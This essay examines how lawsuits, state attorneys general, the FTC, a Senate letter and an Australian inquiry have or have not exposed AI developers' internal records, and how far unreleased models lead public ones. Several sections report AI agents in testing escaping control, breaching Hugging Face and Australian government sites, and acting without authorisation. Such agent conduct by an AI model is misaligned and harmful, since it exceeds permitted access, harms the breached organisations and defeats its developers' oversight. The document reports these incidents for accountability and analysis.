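Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' case relies partly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firmer barrier.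 This design choice is public, but only internal records would show why OpenAI made it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since discontinued the model. The allegations are unproven.

Plaintiffs continue to file cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three on 16 October. But a case can end before it produces many internal records. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlement, whose terms the parties did not disclose, ended the prospect of a trial at which her lawyers could have presented internal records on design and testing.

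### What lawsuits leave out

The Times does not have to prove that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a judge would probably find test results on that question irrelevant. People also usually can't sue over a disaster that hasn't happened. Whistleblower laws have much the same weakness.

The records also come late. Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and Alsup described the downloads in 2025. Records that late can still help decide financial liability, but they are useless for deciding whether a model is safe to use, because the developer will have replaced the model several times by then.

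Companies can respond to lawsuits by writing less down, and there is good evidence that Google did so. In an antitrust ruling in August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the lengths to which the company went to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". For years, Google had set employees' chats to delete after 24 hours by default. If safety staff at a frontier developer began leaving fewer written records, outside assessors working inside the company and its own investigators after an incident would also have less to examine.

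The tobacco cases show how much more a lawsuit can release if the plaintiff insists on it. Minnesota sued the cigarette companies in 1994, and the 1998 settlement required them to keep millions of pages of internal documents open to the public. A national settlement with 46 states later that year required them to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, now hosts an archive of more than 14 million documents. For more than twenty years, researchers have searched these records for things that no lawyer had thought important.

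No archive like the tobacco one exists for AI. Anthropic's settlement with book authors required it to destroy its pirated copies of the books, but not to publish its internal correspondence. A family that has lost a child may also need the money or want the case to end, and can hardly be expected to hold out for an archive. State governments are better placed to do that. But this route can be slow, as some of the most damaging tobacco documents were more than forty years old when the public first saw them.

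### State attorneys general

States can demand records before they sue. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena whose subjects included its treatment of minors, its handling of health data and model sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user). *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal had seen the subpoena. The public therefore knows what the states asked for but not what OpenAI gave them. The public also did not learn what OpenAI gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who met its lawyers in September 2025 and then sent the company a critical letter. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) quotes at length from the letter, which contains the attorneys general's conclusions but not the company's records.

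*Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* (Brewer, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and Texas sued on 23 October. The eight accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* notes that they also refer to the families' suits and to reported hacking incidents. An allegation is not more likely to be true because a state repeats it, so these complaints add less evidence than their number suggests. The eight states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). This demand could matter more, because if a judge lets it go forward, the states would have grounds to ask for records about automated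 AI research.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the most directly about safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested experimental models without adequate safeguards, and that this was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his office's statement that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Outsiders had been able to roughly date only about five such cases. The figure of 80 comes from the state and can't be checked against any public list.

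The complaint also describes how the investigation went, which is rare. Bonta's office says OpenAI gave it little more than material that was already public, including "self-serving blog posts", and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and would keep engaging with the office. Both accounts could be accurate. The state served its investigative subpoena only in late September, and large companies often argue about the scope of a demand for more than two months. But if a state with the power to compel answers got mostly public material in its first two months, officials who rely on voluntary cooperation should not expect much. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, discovery would cover monitoring, containment and the decision to keep testing, which copyright plaintiffs had no reason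 to ask about.

### The FTC and the Senate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer. Two weeks later, the commission confirmed to CBS News that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. By late October the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation,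 Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

So far the public has learned that the investigation exists and roughly what it covers. Federal law keeps most of the material confidential unless the commission uses it in a case. The FTC can publish more when it studies an industry instead of pursuing a violation. In January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to provide information about their partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). A year later its staff published a report on how the deals worked. A similar study of internal deployment could give the public its first comparison of several developers based on records they had to provide.

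Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach with a letter to Altman dated 9 September. He asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Altman has no legal obligation to comply with the letter unless a subpoena follows.

Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that METR had not determined when the company became aware of the behaviour, because its review mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's emails and alert logs could show when it knew. According to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to the report it had already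 published. If it has given Hawley anything further, press coverage has not reported it.

### The Australian hearing

An Australian parliamentary committee obtained more information from OpenAI in one day than the American inquiries have so far made public. On 6 October 2026, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered its questions about agents that had entered Australian government websites, including a Medicare statistics portal.

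The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August and told the government by emailing a publicly listed address. Of the 84 days between the breach and the warning, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 to notice the breach and then between 10 and 40 to tell the victim. Kwon said staff had wanted to understand the facts first and conceded that this was a mistake. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

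The inquiry also revealed that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, and was checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. The company had said the week before that it was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. A regulator that won the right to see those logs would need similar computing power to read them, or would have to trust OpenAI's models to do it.

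Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now devoted a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improving alignment. Anthropic's figure for safety work, about 6% during one week in July, looks much lower, but Anthropic counted only its research computing and may define safety work differently. With more time, the committee could have asked both companies to use the same definition.

The committee had to take most of these answers on trust. Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee has little practical power over someone who stays in California. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. To test that answer, the committee would have needed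 to know how Anthropic searched the transcripts and how often its method misses a breach.

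## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

Court records and official inquiries have so far revealed little about how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones. Other sources have revealed more, but their accounts seem to conflict. METR saw four companies' internal models in early 2026 and reportedly found none well ahead of the best model already described in public. By autumn, insiders were claiming a wide gap. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "lead" to mean three different things.

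### Two delays and a gap

- The disclosure lag is the time from a model's first internal use to the first public evidence of it.
- The release lag is the time from first internal use to release.
- The capability gap is the difference in ability, on a given date, between the best internal model and the best public one.

The disclosure lag and the release lag can move in opposite directions. A company that announces a model on the day its staff start using it, but never releases it, has no disclosure lag and an endless release lag. The capability gap also depends on the speed of progress. If models gain two points a month on some test and the public gets each one three months late, the gap is six points. If progress speeds up to four points a month, the gap grows to 12 points, even though the delay is still three months.

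| Model | Internal use | First public evidence | Release | Disclosure lag | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended in August 2022 | February 2023, unnamed, in Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 | 5 to 6 months | About 7 months |
| o1 | Known inside OpenAI by November 2023 | November 2023, in press reports on a project called Q* | September 2024, as a preview | Unknown | At least 9 months |
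| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | 26 March, exposed draft; 7 April, system card | Selected partners only | 30 days to the draft, 42 to the card | No general release |
| OpenAI's model for the May geometry result | By about 11 May 2026 | 20 May | Not known | At least 9 days | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | By 1 August | From 3 September | Unknown | At least 33 days |
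| OpenAI's model for the Navier–Stokes proof | By 1 September 2026 | 8 September | Not known | At least 7 days | Not known |

Accounts of how long Anthropic used Mythos Preview before the public heard of it vary from one month to at least six weeks, and both figures are right because they use different end points. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company let staff use an early version widely from 24 February. It was worried enough about the model's abilities to hold a 24-hour alignment review first, which it had never done before. Fortune reported the exposed draft 30 days after 24 February, and Anthropic released the card 42 days after that same date.

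Anthropic also published its first risk report that February. The most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who relied on the report had outdated information almost immediately.

The table cannot show whether the lags are getting longer, because the starting points differ. GPT-4's lag is counted from the end of pretraining, when the model still needed months of work, whereas Mythos Preview's is counted from a point when Anthropic's staff could already use it. Journalists later linked Q* to o1, but in November 2023 it was still a research project. The three OpenAI models of 2026 were in use by the dates listed, and possibly earlier.

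### What METR's comparison covers

The best evidence for a small gap is a finding attributed to METR's first Frontier Risk Report. None of the internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared in early 2026 was significantly more capable than the best model publicly documented by 19 May, when the report came out. The report's executive summary doesn't include this comparison, so the finding deserves somewhat less weight than the conclusions METR put there.

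The finding compares internal models that METR examined between 16 February and 16 March with the public record two months later. If the finding is right, then within 64 to 92 days of METR's examination, the public could read about a model roughly as good as any METR had seen. This puts a useful upper limit on the delay, but it doesn't measure the gap in March, or in May, when the companies may have had better models.

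A model can be documented without being released. By 19 May Mythos Preview had a system card of more than 200 pages, but only selected partners could use the model. It was Anthropic's most capable model during most of METR's window, so it was probably among the models METR received. If so, the finding may show little more about Anthropic than that it documented Mythos Preview before METR published. Customers without special access had Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview's scores as "a striking leap" over that model's. Anthropic's staff could therefore already use a considerably more capable model than most customers could during METR's assessment.

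METR also had to trust each company to provide its best model. During the assessment window, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. Outsiders do not know whether METR received that model.

### Results from unreleased models

Stronger evidence of a gap began to appear on 20 May, the day after METR's report. OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros fit the hypothesis. An unreleased research version of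 Claude raised the figure to 67.2% but failed to prove the hypothesis. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced that Claude had helped him find a full proof of the hypothesis.

These results suggest that METR's comparison was out of date by the time people read it. OpenAI was already using the model behind the geometry result by about 11 May, eight days before the report. The results don't contradict METR, because they came from later models or at least from later work.

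OpenAI's summer releases show how a company's internal models can stay ahead of its public ones even while it keeps releasing models. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model behind ten further results as "an internal version of Astra". OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only about a month later, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the company credited Astra with new results on open problems.

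But OpenAI already had a better model. Five days after Astra's release began, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time. According to the news aggregator ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), OpenAI called the internal model behind the proof "significantly more capable" than Astra. Each release gives outsiders access to an older internal model, while the company's staff may already be using the next one.

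### What the mathematics can show about the gap

A released model may be capable of a result that only an unreleased model has produced, because companies may spend far more on such attempts than a customer would. ClawBeat puts the Navier–Stokes effort at about 10,000 agents running for 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of agent time, at a cost of millions of dollars. The ten summer results supposedly cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many failed attempts it had paid for. A fair comparison would give a released model the same problems, instructions and budget, and count both models' failures.

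Public models had also helped people make progress on related problems. Willison (2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. In Codex they mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Their work suggests that part of the apparent gap comes from how people use the models, but it doesn't show that a public model could have done it alone, because two expert mathematicians guided it.

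Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's internal model had trained on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer his question about training. If the drafts were in the training data, the proof is weaker evidence of the model's own ability, and only OpenAI's records could show whether they were.

The proofs also differ in how far outsiders can check them. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which a computer can check. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report that Andrew Sutherland of MIT verified it on his own computer and had seen at least three other mathematicians do the same. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes the president of the institute that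 awards the prize, who expects a "long and difficult" journey to real understanding. A correct proof is evidence of ability even if nobody understands it yet, so his caution matters more for mathematics than for measuring the gap.

Other claims are harder to use as evidence. In a study described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions. In October OpenAI also claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until it is convinced the proof is correct. Until the proof is released, this claim adds almost nothing to what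 outsiders know about OpenAI's models.

The gap may also be smaller in other fields than in mathematics. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of approaches and use Lean to reject the failures, but few kinds of work have such a reliable automatic check. The Axios sources claimed rapid advances in science, cybersecurity and AI research as well, and Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. That attack is good evidence of dangerous ability, but it does not show how much better those models were than the public ones.

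### A measurement on one scale

OpenAI's pretraining figures come closest to a direct comparison, because the company tested its models on the same private code. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 (lower is better), and Microsoft considers it to be in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model that first gave OpenAI groundbreaking mathematical results scored about 0.76. The difference of about 0.06 is three-quarters of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

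This apparently large gap may not have existed in November, when OpenAI published the figure. The company doesn't name the 0.76 model or say when its staff began using it, and by then it might have released that model or a better one. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that OpenAI's next internal model is ahead of GPT-6.2, which is better evidence about the gap in November, though it leaves out the later stages of training.

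Anthropic has published nothing similar. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects the unredacted version of METR's October assessment contains equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, but says he has no private information. If he is right, METR already has some of the evidence needed to compare the company's internal and public models on one scale.

### Why the lead may shrink or grow

The evidence for a growing capability gap is stronger than the evidence for a longer release lag. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, the same release lag would produce a capability gap about twice as large. This inference is rough because METR's estimate was uncertain and covered only one company.

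Competition pushes companies to release sooner, because a company that holds back a better model loses sales and risks being overtaken by a rival that releases first. In autumn 2026, the clearest effect of rivalry was on how soon results were disclosed. OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, found a proof on 5 September and published it three days later. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof five days after finding it, although Anthropic was going public that week and he called the timing "horrible". But neither announcement gave the public access to the model that had done the work.

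Safety concerns can lengthen the release lag. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

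A pause in training can narrow the gap by giving public models time to catch up, whereas withholding a finished model widens it. During its training pause that autumn, OpenAI could still have released models it had already trained. Anthropic's delay to the pretraining of a recent model also slowed its internal progress.

Security limits can also give users different access to the same model. Anthropic offered one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A programmer doing ordinary work might see little difference between the two, but an independent security researcher using Fable 5 could lack the blocked capabilities for as long as the safeguards stayed in place.

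Mills reports that some insiders want to go further by keeping the most capable models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. The release lag for those models would then never end. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes an early version of this approach, in which OpenAI gives chosen experts the results of its internal models to examine and explain. The experts can judge the results but cannot test how the models behave.

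Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a strong model private if it speeds up their own research. Rivals cannot use it, and the company can run experiments on computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Anthropic concluded in April that factors other than AI-accelerated research explained Mythos Preview's unusually large gains, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. By November OpenAI was reporting "meaningful design contributions" from AI to its most recent models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. If he is right, a few weeks of exclusive use could become worth much more to a developer than the sales it would lose by waiting.

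## Whether working inside a developer gives safety researchers better knowledge

Safety researchers who want to know what a company's unreleased models can do, or how it trains them, can try to get a job there. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that insiders might have "more information" for safety research, along with stronger models and collaborators. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave learning as one of his reasons for changing jobs in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and his ideas about how to solve alignment were fairly abstract. He wanted to see what putting them into practice would involve, and expected "to learn a ton" even if he didn't stay.

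The argument has four premises:

1. Employees learn facts relevant to safety that outsiders lack.
2. These facts improve their research or their judgement.
3. They can act on what they learn.
4. The gain outweighs the costs of joining.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* discusses other reasons people join or avoid a developer besides knowledge, such as whether they want that company to become more powerful.

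### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimates that the private information he would normally see as an employee of a frontier developer would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing today everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months from now.

The number measures how useful the information is, not how long companies keep secrets. The crystal ball would show him future news and rumours about every company, while the job would show him one company's private facts, some of which might never become public.

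Shlegeris considers three areas of knowledge and ranks safety practice first. Employees know much more than he does about how companies train current models to behave as intended, what goes wrong and how staff fix it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks it could be important to know how a company combines safety training with capability training when judging whether a model might scheme (pretend to share its developer's goals while pursuing others). Employees can also see how colleagues react to evidence of misalignment and which of them are trustworthy. Outsiders find this hard to judge, even though it isn't secret.

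He ranks model capabilities second. OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-4 and o1 long before the public did, but he thinks competition now makes companies release models so soon after testing that employees learn little about capabilities before outsiders do. Employees can also misjudge models. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most people at American AI companies seem to have expected.

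Algorithms and model architecture come last. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. Shlegeris takes this as a sign that the leading companies have few important technical secrets. He also doubts that most such secrets matter for safety, but lists three that did or would have been useful to know:

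- Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its quantity of training data, before DeepMind published them.
- He thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability.
- OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason in a chain of thought.

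The last example shows that his categories overlap. Shlegeris still wants to know how companies train their reasoning models, because training a model to give more acceptable final answers could also change what it writes in its chain of thought. If so, a clean chain of thought would be weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. The training method is a fact about algorithms, the area he ranks last, but anyone who relies on monitoring would want to know it.

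### How much weight the estimate can bear

Shlegeris says he is "not very sure" of the result. His estimate is also specific to him, and he is unusually well connected. He talks to researchers at frontier developers all the time, and some occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of important secrets. An academic without those contacts would probably learn more from the same job.

He reports that the median view among company staff he has asked is similar to his own. This is a useful check because employees have information he lacks. But he doesn't say how many he asked, and they can't share the confidential information behind their answers. He would like someone to do a proper survey, but nobody appears to have published one.

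In replies to Shlegeris's post, some readers question what he infers from open-weight models. One believes that companies have kept many trade secrets, and finds this hard to reconcile with how closely open models follow theirs. This reader suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain more of that closeness than Shlegeris allows. Shlegeris accepts that distillation makes open-weight developers' algorithms look more advanced than they are. Another reader argues that open models are further behind than their test scores suggest, but attributes most of the gap to computing power, which would not undermine Shlegeris's conclusion about secrets.

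The estimate may also be out of date. Shlegeris wrote it after Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but he doesn't discuss the mathematical results that unreleased models produced from May onwards. Those results suggest that employees were further ahead of outsiders in knowing what models could do than he assumed, at least in mathematics.

### What 2.5 months is worth as progress speeds up

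Researchers often measure AI progress by how much time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. If that time doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(2.5/d) in 2.5 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 2.5 months | A 10-hour limit becomes | Time for the same growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | About 15 hours | 2.5 months |
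| 2 months | 2.4 times | About 24 hours | 5 months |
| 1 month | 5.7 times | About 57 hours | 10 months |

If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a model 2.5 months ahead of the one a researcher knows about could therefore handle tasks almost six times as long, rather than about one and a half times as long. Someone planning a research project could cope with the smaller gap but would have much more trouble with the larger one, because the project might address problems that newer models no longer have.

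These factors do not measure how much better an employee's model is than a customer's, because Shlegeris's 2.5 months combines all three areas, and the largest part comes from safety practice. Knowing how a company does character training does not become 1.5 times as useful when models can handle tasks 1.5 times as long. The calculation also assumes the lead stays fixed, although whatever speeds up research could change how long companies keep things private.

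Shlegeris expects competition to shrink the lead in the near term, but thinks it could grow sharply if AI speeds up one company's research so much that that company pulls well ahead. Companies may also sell more finished products that hide what the underlying model is doing, so outsiders could use the latest model and still learn little about it. He thinks he gets enough information as an outsider to make reasonable decisions now, but that companies may be most secretive when information matters most. A researcher choosing a job for several years therefore has to estimate both how much employees know today and how fast AI will progress over that time.

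### What employees can and cannot see

Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "compute multipliers", innovations that make training more efficient. Anthropic told only the employees who needed to know about each one, so very few people could leak them all. He argued that if everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, the company would certainly have a leaker and a spy.

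OpenAI had similar barriers around o1, its first reasoning model, then code-named Strawberry. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) quotes a source who called its workings "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that employees could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had clearance, a practice called "information tenting".

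These barriers mostly protect methods for making models more capable, which Shlegeris considers the least important kind of inside knowledge for safety. An employee who knows nothing about a compute multiplier could still see how a model misbehaves in testing. But Shlegeris thinks o1's training method was one of the few technical secrets that mattered for safety, and a safety researcher at OpenAI without clearance could have missed it too.

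Shlegeris guesses that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. If all the information in that gap is equally valuable, even a chief executive's knowledge would be worth less than five months of foresight. This is a rough inference from two guesses, and it may not hold if the few facts only executives know matter most.

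Most employees also see inside only one company. If Anthropic's staff discovered a better way to detect deception, a researcher at OpenAI might hear about it no sooner than an academic would. Gossip helps somewhat, and Shlegeris often hears about one company from friends at another, but it is unreliable. For example, he has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

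Informal contacts with employees narrow the gap, but outsiders learn only what those employees are willing to say. Shlegeris's friends in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, and the more sensitive facts come from other researchers who volunteer them. He thinks this gossip might stop if AI progress becomes very fast.

### Whether inside knowledge improves research and judgement

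Shlegeris knows some company employees whose views on the risk of misalignment changed moderately after they learned how their companies train models and handle alignment problems. Others told him that the private information made little difference. METR was surprised by what it found during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, which is better evidence that private data can change an expert's mind.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he expected to lose some information about the most advanced models, but thought that public information was enough to show that policymakers should act urgently. He also wrote that there was no large gap between what companies had internally and what the public could use. On that point his judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's, though it is now two years old. His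 view also suits his aim of persuading policymakers better than it suits technical research. Policymakers need evidence they can check, but a researcher trying to improve a company's alignment training needs to know how the company does it.

Details of alignment training are the best example of knowledge that researchers can get almost nowhere but inside a developer. One person replying to Shlegeris asks why companies guard character training so closely when it seems less commercially sensitive than methods for making models more capable. Another says it is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes the rules its models should follow and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation. Both could be right, because outsiders can learn what a developer wants from published rules and study one method through an open implementation, but still not know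 how the company trains the model it sells or how that training interacts with everything else it does to the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could describe their alignment training openly with little risk, so employees have this advantage partly because companies choose not to publish.

Reading private documents is also a small part of what employees can do. As another reply points out, they can run their own experiments or question the people who ran them. If a training method is reported to have made a model more honest, an employee might be able to change the method, retrain the model and see whether the improvement lasts, while an outsider has to accept the result as reported. Shlegeris deliberately leaves out the benefit of using the newest models to speed up research, so his estimate may understate how much someone learns from doing research inside a developer.

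Employees can also hear about ideas years before anyone knows whether they will succeed. One reader considers this much more informative than social media posts, while accepting that some of the ideas will fail. An outsider who could see 2.5 months into the future would still miss most of these ideas.

But working inside a developer can also make people less well informed. According to one reply, employees who are convinced that they and their colleagues already know the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups.

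### Using what they learn

Employees can use inside knowledge without publishing anything. An engineer who finds that a training method teaches a model to hide mistakes can try to get the company to change the method. An employee can also drop a project after learning that a colleague has already solved the problem.

Sharing inside knowledge with outsiders is much harder. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. These terms are generous for a company employee, but they still give Anthropic control over what he publishes on the subject where he likely has the most inside knowledge.

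Outsiders find it difficult to judge how far to trust Anthropic, and a reader of Carlsmith's post hoped that he would help them decide. He could tell them whether his general opinion of the company had gone up or down, but if the reason was a confidential test result, they would have to take his word for it.

Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable at a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too restrictive for him. Even OpenAI's directors, who had power over the chief executive, could face pressure over published research. According to Fortune (2024), chief executive Sam Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

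People who leave a developer can take some of their knowledge with them. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the examples of Jade Leung, formerly OpenAI's governance lead and now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its *AI 2027* report. Confidentiality agreements can stop former employees from repeating specific facts. Their understanding of how a company makes decisions is easier to use, because they can apply it without disclosing a document. It should also stay useful for longer than knowledge of a particular model.

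### Pay, colleagues and judgement

Employees may also interpret what they learn differently because of where they work. Carlsmith worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber and that his salary or shares could influence him. He had already published many of his main views, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with him and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. Brundage found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day.

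Palazzolo reports in *The Cult of Anthropic* that some researchers call the company's devoted staff "cultish". Anthropic seems more concerned that money will attract the wrong people. Mills reports that the company asks job candidates in interviews about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, and that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. An interview may screen out some people who care mostly about money, but it can't show how someone will judge a dangerous model after owning shares for several years.

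A researcher who joins a developer and becomes less worried about its models may have learned reassuring facts or may have adopted their colleagues' opinions. Outsiders can't tell which, because the facts are confidential, and the researcher may not be sure either. Shlegeris doesn't say whether the employees who changed their minds became more or less worried. Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would not move closer to those of Anthropic's staff, since he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That is sensible for someone who joins a company partly to learn, but it means outsiders can't treat a change in his views as evidence of what he found.

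Jacob Coxon's resignation shows that salary and colleagues do not win everyone over. According to Fortune (2026), he had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and left saying that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Having worked at both makes him less dependent on one employer's view. But public examples like his cannot show how often working inside a company changes people's judgement, because employees who gradually stop worrying have nothing to announce.

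Staying outside does not guarantee independence either. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025, when his wife was already its president. Wiblin observes that because of her stake, others could not see Karnofsky as independent no matter where he worked. A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggests that a warning may be more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interests, but thinks that people addressing the public should still avoid financial conflicts of interest. METR's evaluators embedded at Anthropic get much of the same inside knowledge as Anthropic's staff without owning shares in the company.
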